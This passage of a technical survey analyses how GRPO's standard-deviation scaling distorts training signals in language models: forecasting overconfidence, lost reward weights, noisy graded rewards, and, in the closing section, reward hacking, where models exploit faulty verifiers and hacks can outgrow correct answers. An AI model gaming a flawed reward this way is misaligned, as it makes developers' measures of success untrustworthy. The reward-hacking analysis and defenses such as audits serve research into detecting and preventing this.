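If the true rate and the forecasts are both 0.7, the target is 0.84. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the target is 0.93, and it keeps rising toward 1 as the forecasts follow it. The two derivations therefore agree for tight groups.

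Bereket and Leskovec found the same feedback loop in a simulation with a true rate of 0.7 and groups of 1,000. When forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 1, scaling did almost no harm, because $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ were equal. When forecasts were concentrated around 0.7, GRPO overestimated the advantage of forecasts that were too high. For that policy, the formula gives a target of about 0.82. The error grew as the policy moved closer to 1.

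A wide spread of forecasts thus offers some protection early in training, but only in large groups. In a group of two, scaling always turns unequal rewards into advantages of +1 and −1, so the higher forecast has an average advantage of $2q-1$ however far apart the two forecasts are.

Scaling does not always make forecasts more extreme than the true rate. If the rate is 0.7 but the forecasts cluster near 0.2, the immediate target is 0.37. Ye and colleagues show that with more than two outcomes, scaling can sharpen the target distribution, flatten it, or move probability from one outcome to another. It sharpens the distribution if rewards within a group vary less for likelier outcomes.

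### Forecasting real events

An earlier experiment with real events had the same problem. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using the Brier reward and four responses per question. With GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without scaling. Many of the GRPO forecasts were exactly 0 or 1.

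Extreme forecasts can be right, so these shares alone do not establish poor calibration. But the GRPO model also gave a probability of exactly 0 to an event that its reasoning described as merely very unlikely. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues explain the overconfidence much as the derivation does. They argue that scaling removes the contrast between the small gains from overconfident forecasts that turn out right and the large losses from those that turn out wrong.

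Without the scaling, the model in that experiment sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish, and the researchers warn that training this way is more sensitive to outliers. They added penalties for such text and trained on about 100,000 more questions. The model's calibration error was then 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model and 0.043 for Polymarket's prices.

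Ye and colleagues ran a more controlled test, in which the runs in each pair differed only in scaling. Their model, GLM-4.5-Air, has 106 billion parameters and searched dated news articles before forecasting. They trained it on 1,028 Polymarket events, many with more than two possible outcomes, using 16 responses per group. They evaluated forecasts with a Brier score that sums the squared errors over all outcomes, so lower is better.

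With the log reward, the model scored 0.779 with scaling and 0.687 without, where lower is better. Scaled training left the forecasts worse than those of the untrained model, which scored 0.731, and worse than giving every outcome the same probability, which scored 0.771. With the Brier reward, the model scored 0.763 with scaling and 0.673 without, but about half of that gap came from unusable outputs, which received the worst possible score. The scaled run produced 121 of these among 3,188 forecasts, compared with 3 in the unscaled run. With the log reward, the scaled run produced 10 and the unscaled run 13, so nearly all of that gap came from the probabilities.

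The models in each pair did not differ significantly in how often their top choice was correct. The scaled models were more confident, and most of their extra error came from poor calibration rather than a weaker ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones. This matches the results on the synthetic and CRISPR questions.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) left out scaling from the start to preserve the scoring rule's incentives. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes/no questions, once with each of five proper scoring rules. The model's calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the log reward and to 0.057 with the Brier reward. It fell only to 0.095 with a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 0.5.

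All five rules have the same best forecast in theory, but they differ in how steeply they penalize errors in different ranges. Scaling would remove most of these differences in tight groups, so the choice of rule would matter much less to a developer who uses it. The study had no scaled runs for comparison.

### When the effect should be weaker

The derivation depends on scoring the whole group on one yes/no outcome. If training instead scored each forecast against the share of yes outcomes in $n$ repetitions of the same event, the sign of the scaled advantage in a tight group would depend only on whether that share was above or below the forecasts. The upward and downward pushes would balance at the median of the observed share, where the two cases are equally likely. For one yes/no outcome, the median is 0 or 1, whichever is more likely. For ten repetitions of an event with a rate of 0.7,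 it is 0.7, and in general it lies within $1/n$ of the true rate.

Most real events happen only once, so each provides only one outcome to train on. Bereket and Leskovec consider training on estimated probabilities instead, but point out that a developer would need reliable estimates in advance. A simulator could generate an independent outcome for each response. The standard deviation of a large group would then hardly depend on any one outcome, so dividing by it would not distort the target. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch, as some methods that sample one response per prompt do, should avoid most of the problem for the same reason.

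The effect is also harmless when the answer is certain and the model can work it out, because the true rate is then 0 or 1 and scaling pushes the forecast in the right direction. A fixed answer is not enough if the model cannot tell a set of questions apart, because the relevant $q$ is then the share of them with a yes answer. The CRISPR questions were partly of this kind, since each had one recorded answer that stayed the same throughout training.

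Models can also become overconfident for reasons unrelated to scaling. *Beyond Binary Rewards* notes that a reward for correctness alone does not penalize guessing, so training on it often worsens calibration. Removing the scaling would not correct this, because the reward does not depend on how accurately the model states its uncertainty.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues tested scaling on a related task in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (June 2026). They trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct to attach a confidence score to each sentence it wrote. The score was supposed to match the model's internal confidence, which they estimated by sampling 20 more responses and checking how often these agreed with the sentence. On their measure of this match, 1 is perfect, and constant or random confidence scores 0.5. Averaged over ten sets of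 questions, the model scored 0.60 before training, 0.78 after training without scaling, and 0.72 after training with scaling.

The improvement of 0.06 comes from a single comparison on one model, and the mechanism behind the overconfident forecasts probably does not explain it. The main part of the reward compared the stated confidence with a graded estimate rather than one yes/no outcome, so by the median argument, scaling should hardly move the best answer. A smaller part did depend on whether the answer was correct, but each response had its own answer and so its own outcome. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues say they dropped the scaling because of the difficulty bias, and the changed weighting of questions could account for some of the gain.

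## Several rewards at once and the loss of their intended weights

In forecasting, standard-deviation scaling made models overconfident even though they trained on a single reward. Developers often combine several rewards. They might give one point for a correct answer and subtract a few hundredths for rambling, choosing these amounts to reflect their priorities. Scaling divides the total by a different number in each group, so the same few hundredths can count for almost nothing on one question and as much as correctness on another.

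### Groups in which only a side reward varies

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and a long correct answer loses 0.01. In one group of eight responses, four are wrong, two are correct and short, and two are correct and long. The standard deviation of their rewards is about 0.5, so dividing by it gives a short correct response an advantage 0.02 higher than a long correct one. In another group, all eight responses are correct and four are long, so the standard deviation is 0.005 and the gap becomes 2.

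Scaling preserves the intended weights within each group because it divides every reward difference by the same number. In the mixed group, correctness still counts a hundred times as much as length. But scaling does not preserve the weights across groups, so length on a question the policy always solves now has as much influence as correctness on a question it solves half the time.

If correctness were the only reward, the all-correct group would be a zero-variance group, but a side reward of any size makes it contribute at full strength. All-correct groups become more common as the policy improves, so side rewards gain influence during training even if their weights stay the same.

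Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derived the general result while training reasoning models to stop once they have an answer. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, about 40% of the written reasoning came after the final answer had first appeared, and most of it repeated earlier checks. They gave a wrong response a reward of 0 and a correct one $1-\beta L_i$, where $L_i$ is the number of tokens written after the answer appears and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If every response in a group is correct, and $\mu_L$ and $\sigma_L$ are the mean and standard deviation of $L$, the advantage is

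$$A_i=\frac{(1-\beta L_i)-(1-\beta\mu_L)}{\beta\,\sigma_L}=-\frac{L_i-\mu_L}{\sigma_L}.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ cancels, so halving it changes nothing in these groups unless $\beta$ is so small that the constant that implementations add to the divisor starts to matter.

$\beta$ still has an effect in groups with both correct and wrong responses. Chang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO for 250 steps at $\beta=0.0002$ and at $\beta=0.0005$. Accuracy improved by 4.0% more with the lower value, while length fell by 4.4% less. A developer can therefore still adjust the penalty under GRPO, but with less control than the reward formula suggests.

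Their remedy is DAPO's dynamic sampling, which drops all-correct and all-wrong groups. The filter has to test correctness rather than total reward, because the length penalty makes total rewards differ within an all-correct group. Dropping these groups also removes the pressure for brevity on questions that the policy always solves, where repeated checking is most wasteful. In their runs, DAPO reached in 50 steps the accuracy that GRPO reached in 250. But they credit this speedup to DAPO's separate penalty on overlong responses, so the result does not measure the filter's benefit. Removing the division by the standard deviation would also preserve $\beta$, since the advantage in an all-correct group would then be $-\beta(L_i-\mu_L)$.

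### A small flaw that costs more than a wrong answer

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, work through a group of eight correct responses in which one scores lower than the others by $\delta$ on a side reward. That response is $7\delta/8$ below the group mean. They compute the standard deviation by dividing the squared deviations by 7 instead of 8, as some training code does, which gives $\delta/\sqrt8$. The scaled score is

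$$-\frac{7\delta/8}{\delta/\sqrt8}=-\frac{7}{\sqrt8}\approx-2.47,$$

whether $\delta$ is 0.01 or 0.5.

In a comparison group, four responses are correct with full marks on the side reward, and four are wrong with no marks on either reward. GRPO adds the two rewards before scaling, which gives each wrong response an advantage of −0.94. The correct response with the tiny flaw receives a penalty more than two and a half times as large.

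When the two responses in a group of two have different rewards, their scaled advantages are always +1 and −1, so they reflect which response scored higher but not by how much. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that GRPO then learns from pairwise comparisons, as do some methods that never assign scores.

A reward's weight then matters only if changing it changes which response scores higher. If correctness earns 1 and good style earns $w$, the possible totals are $0$, $w$, $1$ and $1+w$. Their order is the same for every $w$ between 0 and 1, so style weights of 0.001 and 0.999 produce exactly the same advantages. When both responses are correct or both are wrong, a difference in style alone produces advantages as large as those from a difference in correctness.

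Larger groups preserve more information. Vojnovic and Yun find that, in the limit of very large groups, GRPO maximizes each question's expected reward divided by the standard deviation of its rewards. Style and correctness then keep their intended ratio within a question, but when only style varies on a question, dividing by the small standard deviation still produces a large update.

### Composer 2's explicit rewards for length and style

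Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this problem as the reason for dropping standard-deviation scaling in a commercial model, a coding agent built from Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. According to the report, when every attempt in a group is equally correct, scaling causes small differences in behavior to be "massively upweighted". Cursor also removed the division by response length because of the length bias that Dr. GRPO's designers had identified.

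Cursor still wanted to influence length and style, so it added rewards for them. Some cover coding style and communication, and others penalize poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving its items unfinished. Cursor also watched for unwanted behaviors during training and occasionally added rewards to discourage them. For example, the model at one point began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it used only the terminal.

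The length penalty follows a curve that rises more and more slowly:

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

The input $x$ measures effort as a weighted sum of several kinds of tokens, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The penalty's slope is $(1+kx)^{-q}$, where the constants $k$ and $q$ set the curvature. With $k=1$ and $q=0.5$, the penalty grows by 1 per unit of effort at the start of a task and by 0.1 per unit after 99 units. Cursor chose this shape because users notice a few extra steps more on a quick request than on a task that takes hundreds of tool calls. According to the report, the penalty led the model to work more efficiently, for example by making several tool calls in parallel.

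Scaling would undo much of this design on tasks that the agent always solves. If the attempts in a group take similar amounts of effort, the curve is nearly straight over that range, and its slope cancels as $\beta$ does. Scaling would then penalize a longer attempt as heavily on a long task as on a short one, relative to the spread of effort in its group.

Cursor explains its choice with this reasoning, not with a comparison to a scaled run. Composer 2 scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real programming tasks, which shows that a developer can train a strong agent without either divisor. The score does not show how much worse the agent would have been with them.

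### Noise in graded rewards

A single reward can cause a similar problem if it is graded and noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes each reward as $r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the response's true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is an error with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of rewards in a group is then about $\operatorname{Var}(f)+\tau^2$. Scaling makes this variance 1, whether it came from differences in quality or from error.

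Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The table compares a group of responses that differ widely in quality with a group of nearly equal responses.

| Standard deviation of true quality | Signal without scaling | Noise without scaling | Signal with scaling | Noise with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

Scaling leaves the ratio of signal to noise within each group unchanged. But it gives a group of nearly equal responses, whose scores differ mostly because of scoring error, as much influence as a group whose responses differ in quality. Li and colleagues conclude that scaling harms training when scores are noisy and close together but can help when scores are reliable.

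They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 10,000 prompts from real conversations and eight responses per prompt. A learned reward model scored quality. Some runs multiplied that score by a diversity measure, either the share of a response's four-word phrases that no other response contained or the share of other responses that differed from it in meaning. The table gives win rates on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4o, along with the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench.

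| Reward | Scaling | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard creative writing (%) | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Yes | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Quality | No | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Quality × new phrases | Yes | 48.5 | 65.3 | 2.79 |
| Quality × new phrases | No | 53.8 | 71.9 | 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | Yes | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| Quality × different meaning | No | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

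Removing the scaling improved quality and diversity in all but one comparison, where the drop of 0.9 points was well within the margin of error. The untrained model gave 5.28 distinct answers, so training on quality alone removed most of its variety with or without scaling. Only training with the reward for different meanings and without scaling left the number above 5.28. On competition mathematics, where a verifier gives an exact 0 or 1, scaling made little difference, as expected from the noise argument.

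Removing the division also changes the average size of an update, which could itself affect the results. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by multiplying the centered rewards by 6, which keeps their typical size close to that of scaled advantages. Their reward for open-ended tasks combines a language model's judgment on specific criteria, a general quality score, and programs that check exact requirements such as word counts.

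In one example, two groups of three responses have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 in the first group and 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 in the second. Subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives both groups advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. If the differences from the mean are instead multiplied by a fixed factor of 6, the best response has an advantage of +3 in the first group and +0.3 in the second.

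In a comparison on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the runs with and without scaling began similarly. The unscaled run then improved faster and reached a higher peak on the training reward and on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions. Weng and colleagues call this a diagnostic experiment. It used a different judge model from their main experiments, so it adds only modest support.

Their measurements show how noisy such rewards can be. They scored the same 16 responses to each of 100 prompts ten times. Without the program checks, the sign of a response's advantage flipped 18.6% of the time between scorings. The checks lowered this to 11.8%. When scores are close together, scaling turns these reversals into full-sized updates in the wrong direction, although it does not cause them.

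### When dropping the scaling failed

The evidence against simply removing the scaling comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA. *GDPO* starts with the same loss of information that Vojnovic and Yun describe. When two responses are each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1, the pairs of totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all produce the same scaled advantages. GRPO therefore gives a response the same advantage whether it meets one more requirement than the other response or two more. Without scaling, the advantages would be ±0.5 in the first case and ±1 in the second.

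They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, sampling four responses per question. The format reward was 0 or 1, depending on the structure of the output, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool calls matched known solutions. The table gives results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
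|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without scaling | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

The unscaled runs reached a higher correctness reward during training than GRPO did, but they never learned the format. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to instability. Another possible cause is that correctness could vary by 6 points and format by only 1, so without scaling most of each update came from correctness. The format reward was also rare at first. If the untrained model followed the format 4.7% of the time on the training questions too, 82% of groups of four would have contained no correctly formatted response.

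Scaling may have taught the model the format through groups whose responses were equally good or bad at calling tools. In such a group, a single well-formatted response would receive a large advantage, just as a single short response does in a group of correct answers. If so, the same amplification that overrides a developer's priorities in Cursor's case helped NVIDIA's model learn a requirement it would otherwise have missed.

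The runs without scaling also kept the settings of an existing GRPO recipe, so a larger weight on format might have prevented the failure. A developer who drops the scaling has to account for each reward's range and how rarely the policy earns it.

### Normalizing each reward separately

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, standardizes each reward within the group before adding them up. If $r_{ik}$ is response $i$'s score on reward $k$ and $w_k$ is that reward's weight, the combined score is

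$$u_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{ik}-\operatorname{mean}(r_{1k},\dots,r_{Gk})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{1k},\dots,r_{Gk})}.$$

The program then subtracts the mean of these scores over the whole batch and divides by their standard deviation. This step uses the same two numbers for every question, so it keeps the size of updates steady without changing the balance between rewards. Training occasionally failed without this step.

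With two responses, meeting one more requirement now gives advantages of ±0.71 and meeting two more gives ±1.41. Liu, Dong and colleagues also count how many different advantage values each method can produce, and GDPO produces the most. That count is weak evidence for GDPO, because subtracting the group mean alone already preserves every difference between totals. GDPO's additional values come from changing each reward's weight from group to group, which gives more credit for a requirement that few responses in the group meet.

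The paper illustrates this benefit with a group of three responses, two of which meet only the first requirement and one only the second. Each response has a total reward of 1, so all the advantages under GRPO are zero and the group provides no training signal. But with equal weights, the advantages under GDPO are also zero, because the two standardized rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

The mathematics experiments used two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on AIME 2024, averaged over 16 answers per problem.

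| Model | Accuracy untrained (%) | Accuracy, GRPO (%) | Accuracy, GDPO (%) | Over 4,000 tokens, GRPO (%) | Over 4,000 tokens, GDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GDPO was more accurate than GRPO on this test and kept more answers within the limit. Models trained with either method were still less accurate than the untrained models, which exceeded the limit in 71% to 92% of their answers. On the four other mathematics tests, GDPO did better than GRPO every time with the smallest model and had mixed results with the other two. The programming experiment added a third reward for code that ran without errors. The two methods passed about the same number of tests, but GDPO produced fewer errors and fewer overlong answers.

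### Whether the intended weights come back

GDPO restores part of the intended weighting by applying the weight after the division, so the weight no longer cancels. In the group of eight correct responses, halving the weight of the side reward halves the penalty from −2.47 to −1.24. But a difference of 0.01 still produces the same penalty as a difference of 0.5. At equal weights, this penalty also still exceeds the one for a wrong answer in the evenly split group, which GDPO raises to −1.87.

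When Liu, Dong and colleagues lowered the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers from the 7-billion-parameter model changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. The share rose clearly only when they lowered the weight to 0.25. They explain that a model tends to maximize whichever reward is easier, and keeping an answer short is easier than solving the problem.

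Changing the reward itself, by giving the length reward only to correct answers, worked better. A short wrong answer then no longer scored higher than a long wrong one. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, and 12.3% of answers exceeded the length limit. With GRPO, accuracy rose to 53.3%, and 29.2% of answers exceeded the limit. Lowering the weight of this conditional reward also steadily increased overlong answers, as a developer would expect.

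Such a condition has no effect in a group where every answer is correct, and Leng and colleagues found that these groups can do lasting harm. They trained three models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. Each task had a main reward and a length reward that was limited when the main reward was low, and writing also had a score from a reward model. Late in the training of Qwen3-4B-Base with GDPO, 16% of the mathematics groups that contributed to the update had eight correct responses out of eight, so the responses in those groups were ranked by length alone.

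Setting the weight of these side rewards to zero raised mathematics scores by more than 7 points on every model but lowered writing scores by more than 4. Halving their weight recovered much less of the loss in mathematics than removing them did.

The CONCUR method starts from GDPO's standardized scores and changes the side scores as little as possible to satisfy two conditions. A response with a higher main reward can't have a lower side score, and all responses with the maximum main reward must have the same side score. On math problems, a side reward can still favor correct answers over wrong ones, but it can no longer rank correct answers against each other, so it contributes nothing when every response is correct.

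The table gives the average score over 15 benchmarks after 300 training steps. CONCUR's figures are for the version that applies both conditions throughout training.

| Model | GRPO | GDPO | CONCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.7 | 54.3 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 57.9 | 58.4 | 64.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | 55.3 | 53.9 | 59.1 |

GDPO had no consistent advantage over GRPO in this mixture, which suggests that its earlier gains depended on the tasks and rewards. CONCUR improved on GDPO by more than 4 points on every model. In an ablation, the gain in mathematics came from the rule that correct answers must have equal side scores, and the gain in writing came from the rule about order.

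Scaling caused only part of the damage in mathematics, and some came from the weights the researchers had chosen. GRPO without scaling still scored more than 6 points below training with no side rewards. The length reward had the same declared weight as correctness, so it could strongly favor brevity among correct answers even without scaling to amplify it.

CONCUR does not restore those weights either. It sets the weight of length to zero among correct mathematics answers, which lowered their length scores. The benchmarks did not measure length, so their results do not reflect this decline. A developer who wants correct answers to be short, as Cursor does, would need a different method.

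### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Even a correctly weighted reward can affect other behavior. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe cases in which correcting one bias strengthens another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a learned reward model known to favor long answers, among other faults. To counter this preference, they subtracted $\lambda$ from the reward for every 100 tokens. They tested three values of $\lambda$, each with four random seeds.

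| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended. But the model also became more confident, its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right, and it answered far fewer trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the decline.

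Lamparth and colleagues argue that the reward model also scores confident answers higher, and that a length penalty discourages qualifications, which make an answer longer and less confident. The overconfident forecasts, by contrast, came from scaling a sound reward.

Scaling could still have contributed to the loss of accuracy. GRPO scales the total reward in each group to a standard deviation of 1, so a heavier length penalty reduces the influence of the reward model's quality score. The runs differed only in penalty strength, so they do not separate this effect from the shift toward confidence.

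Such side effects are hard to detect with the usual tests of reward models, which score a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure computed on a fixed set, even one that uses the true reward, can always tell a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias or lowers true quality. Comparing the responses that models write after training with and without the correction can tell them apart, if the comparison covers other traits such as confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed was reported with all the evidence needed.

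They also retested a published method that removes the statistical relation between reward and length. Across five reward models, it cut the average strength of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses to all prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and in three of them this new bias was larger than the original length bias. It would affect GRPO, because subtracting the group mean leaves only the reward differences between responses to the same prompt.

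## Reward hacks and the weight a rare exploit receives

Most of the rewards in the previous section measured something the developer wanted, even where training gave them the wrong weights. A reward can also be mistaken, as when a test suite passes a broken program or a judge model approves an answer with no content. Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the developer did not intend, and an exploit is a response that does so.

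Baselines and standard-deviation scaling depend only on the rewards, so they treat an exploit exactly like a correct answer with the same reward. The faulty reward causes the hack, and normalization affects how quickly training makes it more common.

### One exploit in a group of sixteen

Suppose a policy samples 16 responses to a question it cannot yet solve. One response passes a faulty check and earns a reward of 1, and the other 15 are genuine attempts that fail and earn 0. The earlier formula for a group with $k$ rewarded responses gives the exploit an advantage of $15/16=0.94$ without scaling and $\sqrt{15}=3.87$ with it. The table shows the group as more responses use the exploit.

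| Exploits in the group | Exploit, unscaled | Honest failure, unscaled | Exploit, scaled | Honest failure, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.94 | −0.06 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | +0.06 | −0.94 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

Each exploit's advantage shrinks as exploits become common, while the penalty on each honest failure grows. Once all 16 responses use the exploit, every advantage is zero. If the policy then found an honest solution, that response would also earn 1 and have an advantage of zero, so training would not reinforce it over the exploit.

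In a group of 16 responses, scaling makes the update about four times as large when one is an exploit and twice as large when eight are. In a one-parameter model like the earlier one, with the same group size and equal learning rates, an exploit takes about 3.5 times as long to grow from 1% to 50% of responses without scaling as with it. Doubling the learning rate of the unscaled run would cut that factor to about 1.8.

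The exploit takes over in both cases. On a single question, scaling changes only the length of the average update, so the policy follows the same path at a different speed. With many questions, scaling also matters because it gives extra weight to those the policy almost always fails, where an exploit may be the only way to earn a reward. MaxRL, which divides by the group mean, gives the lone exploit an advantage of 15.

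Scaling does not affect whether the policy samples the exploit in the first place. A behavior with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in only 1.6% of groups of 16, so chance matters early on. *Checking the Checkers* describes one set of runs against a judge model in which 5 of 10 random seeds collapsed into responses that fooled the judge.

### Verifier quality and the direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reached a similar conclusion about speed for verifiers that make random errors. They measure a verifier's quality by

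$$J=\text{share of correct responses accepted}-\text{share of wrong responses accepted}.$$

$J$ is the gap between the average reward of a correct response and that of a wrong one. In a large group, the gap between their average advantages is also $J$ without scaling, and $J/\sigma$ with scaling, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Because $\sigma$ is positive, dividing by it cannot reverse the direction of learning. When Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial errors in the reward, validation accuracy rose for positive $J$ and fell for negative $J$.

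Verifier errors also affect how much dividing by $\sigma$ speeds up learning late in training. With a perfect verifier, $\sigma$ approaches zero as the policy improves, so the division enlarges the updates and the share of wrong answers falls as $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, $\sigma$ stays well above zero and the share falls only as $1/t$.

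The theory predicts that any verifier with positive $J$ eventually leads to the same accuracy, but a limited training run may end well below that level. *Checking the Checkers* reports that accuracy at $J=0.3$ ended at 16.0% when most errors were rejections of correct programs and at 14.6% when most were acceptances of wrong ones. Training with accurate rewards reached 20.8%.

A policy can learn an exploit that works reliably, but it cannot learn to cause random errors. The same survey describes arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier accepted wrong answers that contained a particular trigger. The damage depended on the product of the trigger's advantage and how often the policy produced it before training. One trigger lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, while the policy did not learn to exploit another that worked only half the time. The same product determines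 the average update in the earlier example, where each answer has its own logit.

### Correct answers and hacks that grow together

Early in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a faulty verifier can increase the number of correct answers and the number of hacks at the same time. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026), Moya, Thornley and Lin worked out when the two diverge. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of all responses that it accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Correct responses then make up $p(1-q)$ of all responses.

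Suppose the share of responses the grader accepts, $p$, rises from 40% to 50%, while the share of accepted responses that are hacks, $q$, rises from 30% to 40%. Correct responses rise from 28% to 30% of all responses, and hacks rise from 12% to 20%. If $p$ and $q$ then both reach 60%, correct responses fall to 24% even though the reward has kept rising. In general, the share of accepted responses that are correct, $1-q$, has to shrink by a larger factor than $p$ grows for correct responses to fall as a share of the total, $p(1-q)$.

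Whether $q$ grows depends on how the policy's parameters connect the different kinds of response. Let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the average scores, in the sense of gradients of log-probability, of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. The hacked share grows if and only if

$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

The first term is positive when the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct responses. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so hacks can reinforce their own growth. If the policy has one logit for each of the three kinds of response, the condition reduces to $q>1/2$, and whichever kind of accepted response is more common gains on the other. In a language model, all three kinds share parameters, so hacks can gain on correct responses even when they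 start as a minority.

In a small simulation with shared parameters, Moya and colleagues found that the effect of training on correctness depended on how common hacks were at the start. When hacks started as 10% of accepted responses, correctness and reward both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The analysis uses the exact gradient, with no standard-deviation scaling, so a faulty reward alone is enough to produce hacking.

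They also used GRPO to train a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to transform a sequence of digits, but the verifier checked only part of the answer. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, so it did not have to discover the exploit. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's test answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

Without outside information about correctness, a developer cannot reliably detect reward hacks. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record, including every response, reward and gradient, would be the same whether or not the accepted responses were correct. No method that relies on this record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without the risk of also reducing correct answers. This includes any choice of baseline or divisor, because both are computed only from the record.

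Checking some accepted answers for correctness provides the missing information. The researchers added a correction that lowers the probability of hacks found in these audits, and adjusted it so that it does not slow the growth in acceptance. Test accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. All the hacks in this task were of one kind, so a small audit might work less well where exploits vary.

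### How an exploit affects the other advantages

In the group of 16, the exploit raises the mean, which makes every honest failure's advantage negative. Reducing the exploit's own advantage afterward does not change this. By the earlier formula for separate weights on correct and wrong responses, the average update would favor the exploit even if its advantage were set to zero, because the penalties on honest failures push probability toward it. With that advantage at zero and half the responses using the exploit, half of the original push would remain.

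*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, September 2026) therefore reduces a suspicious response's influence before computing the baseline. The method scores each response in two ways. If the training score is much higher than the second score, the method treats the response as less reliable and lowers its weight. The table compares ways of using a weight of 0.01 for the lone exploit and 1 for each honest failure.

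| Method | Exploit | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no weights | +3.87 | −0.258 |
| GRPO, weights applied afterward | +0.039 | −0.258 |
| Weighted mean and standard deviation | +0.39 | −0.026 |
| STAR-GRPO | at most 0.01 in size | at most 0.0007 in size |

Using the weights to compute the mean and standard deviation protects the honest responses better than applying them after normalization, but it leaves the exploit with an advantage ten times as large. Giving the exploit less weight also lowers the standard deviation, and dividing by this smaller number restores part of the exploit's advantage. STAR-GRPO avoids this by using a scale shared across the batch, limiting the influence of extreme rewards, and shrinking the whole group's update when its scores are unreliable.

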